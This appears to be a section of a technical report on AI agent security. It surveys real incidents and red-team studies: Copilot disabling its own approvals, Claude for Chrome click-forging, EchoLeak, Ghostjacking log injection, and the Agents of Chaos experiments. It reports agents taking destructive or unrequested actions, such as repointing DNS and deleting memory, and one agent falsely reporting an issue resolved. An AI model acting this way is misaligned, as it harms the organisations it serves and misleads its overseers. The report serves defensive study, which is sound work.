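People also tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and this share rises with experience. An agent that makes fewer mistakes per action may still cause larger losses because its users let it do more.

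Better models weaken the case for checks that interrupt people over actions they could easily undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent reverse its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The system still asks before an agent reads a sensitive file, because a leak can't be undone. A completed payment can be just as hard to reverse, so payment limits have to apply before the money is sent.

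## Attacks on deployed agents

Criminals have attacked companies through deployed agents, but most public knowledge of such attacks comes from researchers. Some researchers found flaws in particular products and reported them before anyone was known to have been harmed. Others set up their own agents and showed what an attacker could do to them. A demonstration usually explains a method more fully than a crime does, but is weaker evidence that attackers will use it.

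### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

In the clearest criminal case, attackers used an AI agent's stolen access tokens without deceiving its model. The agent was Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift used OAuth tokens to connect to each business's Salesforce customer database. Google's threat intelligence team reported that between August 8 and August 18, 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many of these databases, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google counted more than 700 organizations whose data the attackers may have reached.

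Salesloft said the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June, and later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens stored there. These were bearer tokens, so the services that accepted them did not require proof that a request came from Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens on August 20. This ended the attackers' access but couldn't protect credentials in the data they had already copied. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in that data and replaced them.

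Drift kept its tokens outside the model's context, as most of the designs described so far would. That protects tokens from prompt injection but not from a break-in at the service that stores them. A credential broker has the same weakness, and a broker that serves hundreds of companies is an especially valuable target. Binding the tokens to a key would have helped only if the thieves couldn't also use the key.

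### Settings and clicks that counted as approval

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, normally asks the user before it runs a command. The setting that controlled this was in a project file that Copilot could edit, a flaw numbered CVE-2025-53773. CNVD's *Microsoft GitHub Copilot远程代码执行漏洞*, an entry in China's national vulnerability database, explains that malicious text in a code repository could make Copilot switch itself to "YOLO mode", in which it ran commands without asking. An attacker could then take over the developer's computer.

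The approval mechanism followed its setting correctly, but the agent could change that setting. Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor rules out this kind of tampering. The agent could edit the settings file without a check, although the file needed at least as much protection as the commands the setting controlled.

Microsoft disclosed the flaw on August 12, 2025. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record, lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 releases before 17.14.12 as affected. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) repeats Microsoft's assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw and that an official fix was available.

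In April 2026, the browser security company LayerX found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, accepted commands from anything running on the claude.ai website, including scripts that another extension had put there. Anthropic then limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, this did not restrict who could send the requests. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

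In July, Manifold Security reported that a malicious extension could still start these tasks by faking the user's click. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. The Hacker News (2026) examined the released code and confirmed the problem. By default, the user still had to approve the task in a separate box before Claude read anything, but if the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran silently.

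Manifold also found that the extension's side panel took its permission mode from its own URL, so a certain URL started the panel with approvals switched off. Only the extension could create that URL, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this one.

Manifold reported both problems in May. Anthropic closed the first report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, and the second because the extension used that address only for tasks the user had chosen to run unattended. Anthropic had fixed neither problem as of July 14. Both problems were in the extension's code and occurred with every Claude model Manifold tried, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

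*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists Manifold's report among four disclosures about agents in roughly ten days that July. In another of the four, PromptArmor found that connectors, which link an assistant to outside services, keep changing after users approve them. If the approval record contains only a connector's name, the approval also covers functions that nobody has reviewed. Storing a hash of the connector's tool definitions would let the runtime detect changes and ask for approval again, although frequent updates would mean many more requests.

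### Credentials that worked in the wrong place

Claude Desktop can run work in a sandbox, where a gateway limits what the agent may contact over the internet, based on permissions in a signed token. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet, an Israeli security startup, found a way around this limit. A malicious document could get the agent to present a permissive token from the attacker's own environment. The gateway would accept the token, and private data could then leave the sandbox.

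The token's signature was genuine, so checking it wasn't enough. The gateway also needed to check which environment the token was for, much as the payment gateway checks the audience of an invoice token. Anthropic fixed the flaw before Tenet described it publicly in August 2026.

Silverfort, an identity security company, looked at attackers who can already run programs on the user's computer. It found that any program running under a Mac user's account could read the credentials that Claude Code stored there. These included credentials for connected MCP servers, and a thief could use them from another machine. macOS can require a password or fingerprint before it releases a secret, and Claude Desktop already used that protection. Silverfort reported the weakness to Anthropic and published advice on detecting the theft.

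Mitiga, a cloud security company, showed that malicious software could edit a Claude Code configuration file to send MCP traffic, including tokens, through an attacker's server. The connected service's logs might still show valid traffic from a trusted source. Replacing the tokens might not help, because the software could keep restoring the malicious configuration. Mitiga advises companies to monitor the file for changes.

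An attacker who controls only the text of an invoice can't do either of these things directly, but might do both through an agent that has shell access.

### Genuine access used for an outsider

An attacker may not need to forge or steal credentials if the agent already has enough access. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw that let an attacker exploit the access held by Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. The security research team Aim Labs found the flaw and published its account in June 2025.

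An attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email could lead Copilot to put confidential information into a web address. The employee's browser would load that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

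Copilot's read access was part of Microsoft's service, and the attacker could not see or change it. Copilot used that access correctly to find documents the employee was allowed to read, but it lacked a check on where the information went next. Labels like those in FIDES could have marked the documents as readable only within the company and stopped the answer from sending their contents elsewhere. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

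In Tenet's main demonstration in August 2026, an agent had permission to read Cloudflare's security logs and to change a company's DNS settings, which determine where its website visitors and email go. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded its text word for word. When an analyst asked the agent to review blocked requests, the agent followed instructions in that text and pointed the company's domain at the attacker. The agent then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

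The attacker couldn't read or write the agent's Cloudflare credentials, but anyone on the internet could put text in the log. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), Jeff Brown warns that with such an agent "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line". The DNS change, which no one had requested, should have been checked but wasn't.

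Tenet ran similar tests with two other services that developers use to monitor software:

- **Datadog.** Websites often expose a key that lets their visitors' browsers submit error reports. Tenet used such a key to submit a false alert, and a coding agent that read the alert ran the attacker's code. The key gave no authority to run anything, but the agent had that authority already.
- **Sentry.** Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent trusted Seer and ran the fix. A provenance label that followed the text through Seer would have shown that the fix came from an outsider.

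Tenet reported its findings to the three companies in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). Tenet said the companies had fixed what they could but couldn't remove the underlying problem themselves. A security log has to record what attackers sent, and customers decide what else the agent that reads the log can do.

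Tenet recommends, among other measures, that a person approve every command an agent runs. This is likely to work poorly for a busy agent, given how often Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. A company could instead give its log-reviewing agent a read-only credential and require a separate approval for any DNS change. This would interrupt people much less often, and the approval request would show a change that the analyst hadn't asked for.

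### Agents that mistook a stranger for their owner

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts, shells and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it. On every turn, OpenClaw loaded the agent's instructions and memory into its context from files the agent could edit.

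In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent refused the researcher's requests because it noticed that the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, wasn't the owner's. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof of ownership. It deleted its memory and configuration files on request, and the researcher was able to give someone else administrative access.

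So the agent could make the right check, but whether it did depended on what was in its context. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to make the comparison. The runtime could instead compare the IDs and refuse administrative actions in every channel unless the request came from the owner's account.

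Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and the agent saved a link to it in its memory. The researcher later added rules, and the agent followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked. An outsider could edit the policy, and nothing checked whether the owner had agreed to the changes.

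The agents also tended to judge a request by how suspicious it sounded. One refused to give an outsider a Social Security number from an email, but provided the full text, including the number, when the outsider asked for the whole email. A check on who was asking would have blocked both requests.

### Forged, replayed and smuggled authority

The table sorts the cases by how the attacker got authority and by the kind of evidence. A false click or a changed setting counts as forged approval because the system acted as if the user had agreed. A stolen token counts as replayed authority even if the thief is the first to misuse it.

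| Authority | Crimes | Disclosed flaws with no known victims | Demonstrations | Check that addresses the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | – | Copilot's approval setting; the false click in Claude for Chrome | The display name and the edited constitution in *Agents of Chaos* | Accept approvals and rules only through a channel that neither the agent nor an outsider can write to |
| Replayed | Drift tokens | Claude Desktop's network token; Claude Code credentials and redirected tokens | – | Tie each token to its intended holder and environment |
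| Smuggled | – | Connectors that change after approval | – | Tie the approval to the exact version reviewed |
| None of these | – | EchoLeak | Tenet's tests with Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry | Remove access the task doesn't need, and check each action and where its data came from |

The Circle wallet finding belongs in the first row because the agent supplied a confirmation that only the user should have given. The deletion of Yue's inbox is closest to the last row, though it involved no attacker.

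The problem in the last row is the hardest to deal with. Better signatures and approval records would have made no difference to EchoLeak or Tenet's tests, because the agents used permissions they actually had and their actions needed no approval. Companies have to decide in advance which permissions an agent should have and which uses of them need a further check.

Smuggling has only one entry, but Kodathala and colleagues' tests of agent runtimes showed that the weakness is common. Attackers may not have exploited it yet, or companies may not have noticed the attacks. An approval log that records only the tool's name would look the same whether or not an attack had happened.

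### What incidents cannot show

None of these cases shows how often attacks on agents succeed. The number of reported incidents depends on three quantities that nobody knows:

```
reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share of successes reported
```

The number of reported incidents doesn't show how secure a system is. Ten reports could come from a fairly secure system, where 1% of 1,000 attempts succeeded and every success became public, or from a very insecure one, where 50% of 2,000 attempts succeeded but only 1% of the successes became public.

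Demonstrations do have a known number of attempts, but they cover very few situations. Tenet's attack on Cloudflare's setup worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code. Even if those attempts were independent, they would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. They are also weak evidence about agents with different models or permissions. Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate failure rates, because a single example is enough to prove a weakness exists.

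Counts of exposed companies can also be misleading. Infosecurity Magazine reported that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable to Tenet's attack, but its figures covered all companies that use the affected services, such as the 42% that use Cloudflare. A company is at risk only if it also has an agent that reads outside text and can act on it. SC Media's count for the Cloudflare attack was much smaller. It reported that at least 48 organizations used a potentially vulnerable setup, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

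Attacks that fail rarely become public. If a gateway refuses a payment to account X, the refusal is usually recorded only in a private log. *Agents of Chaos* is unusual because it also describes five cases where agents resisted, including one where they refused to help fake an email. Without such reports, a company can't compare two designs by counting their incidents. A design with no incidents may be secure, or it may have too few users to interest an attacker.

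Successful attacks can also go unreported because nobody notices them. Requests made with a stolen token are valid, and an agent that changes DNS settings with its own credentials appears to be doing its job. Drift's customers learned of the theft partly because Google and Salesloft investigated it and notified them. A small company whose agent paid one false invoice might record the payment as an ordinary bookkeeping error.

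Public records of these flaws are incomplete. Anthropic fixed the Claude Desktop flaw without issuing a CVE, according to SecurityWeek, and The Hacker News found no CVE for either problem in Claude for Chrome. Copilot's flaw has a CVE, but the official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), mentions only command injection. A search of such descriptions for approval failures would therefore miss this case, in which the agent switched approval off.
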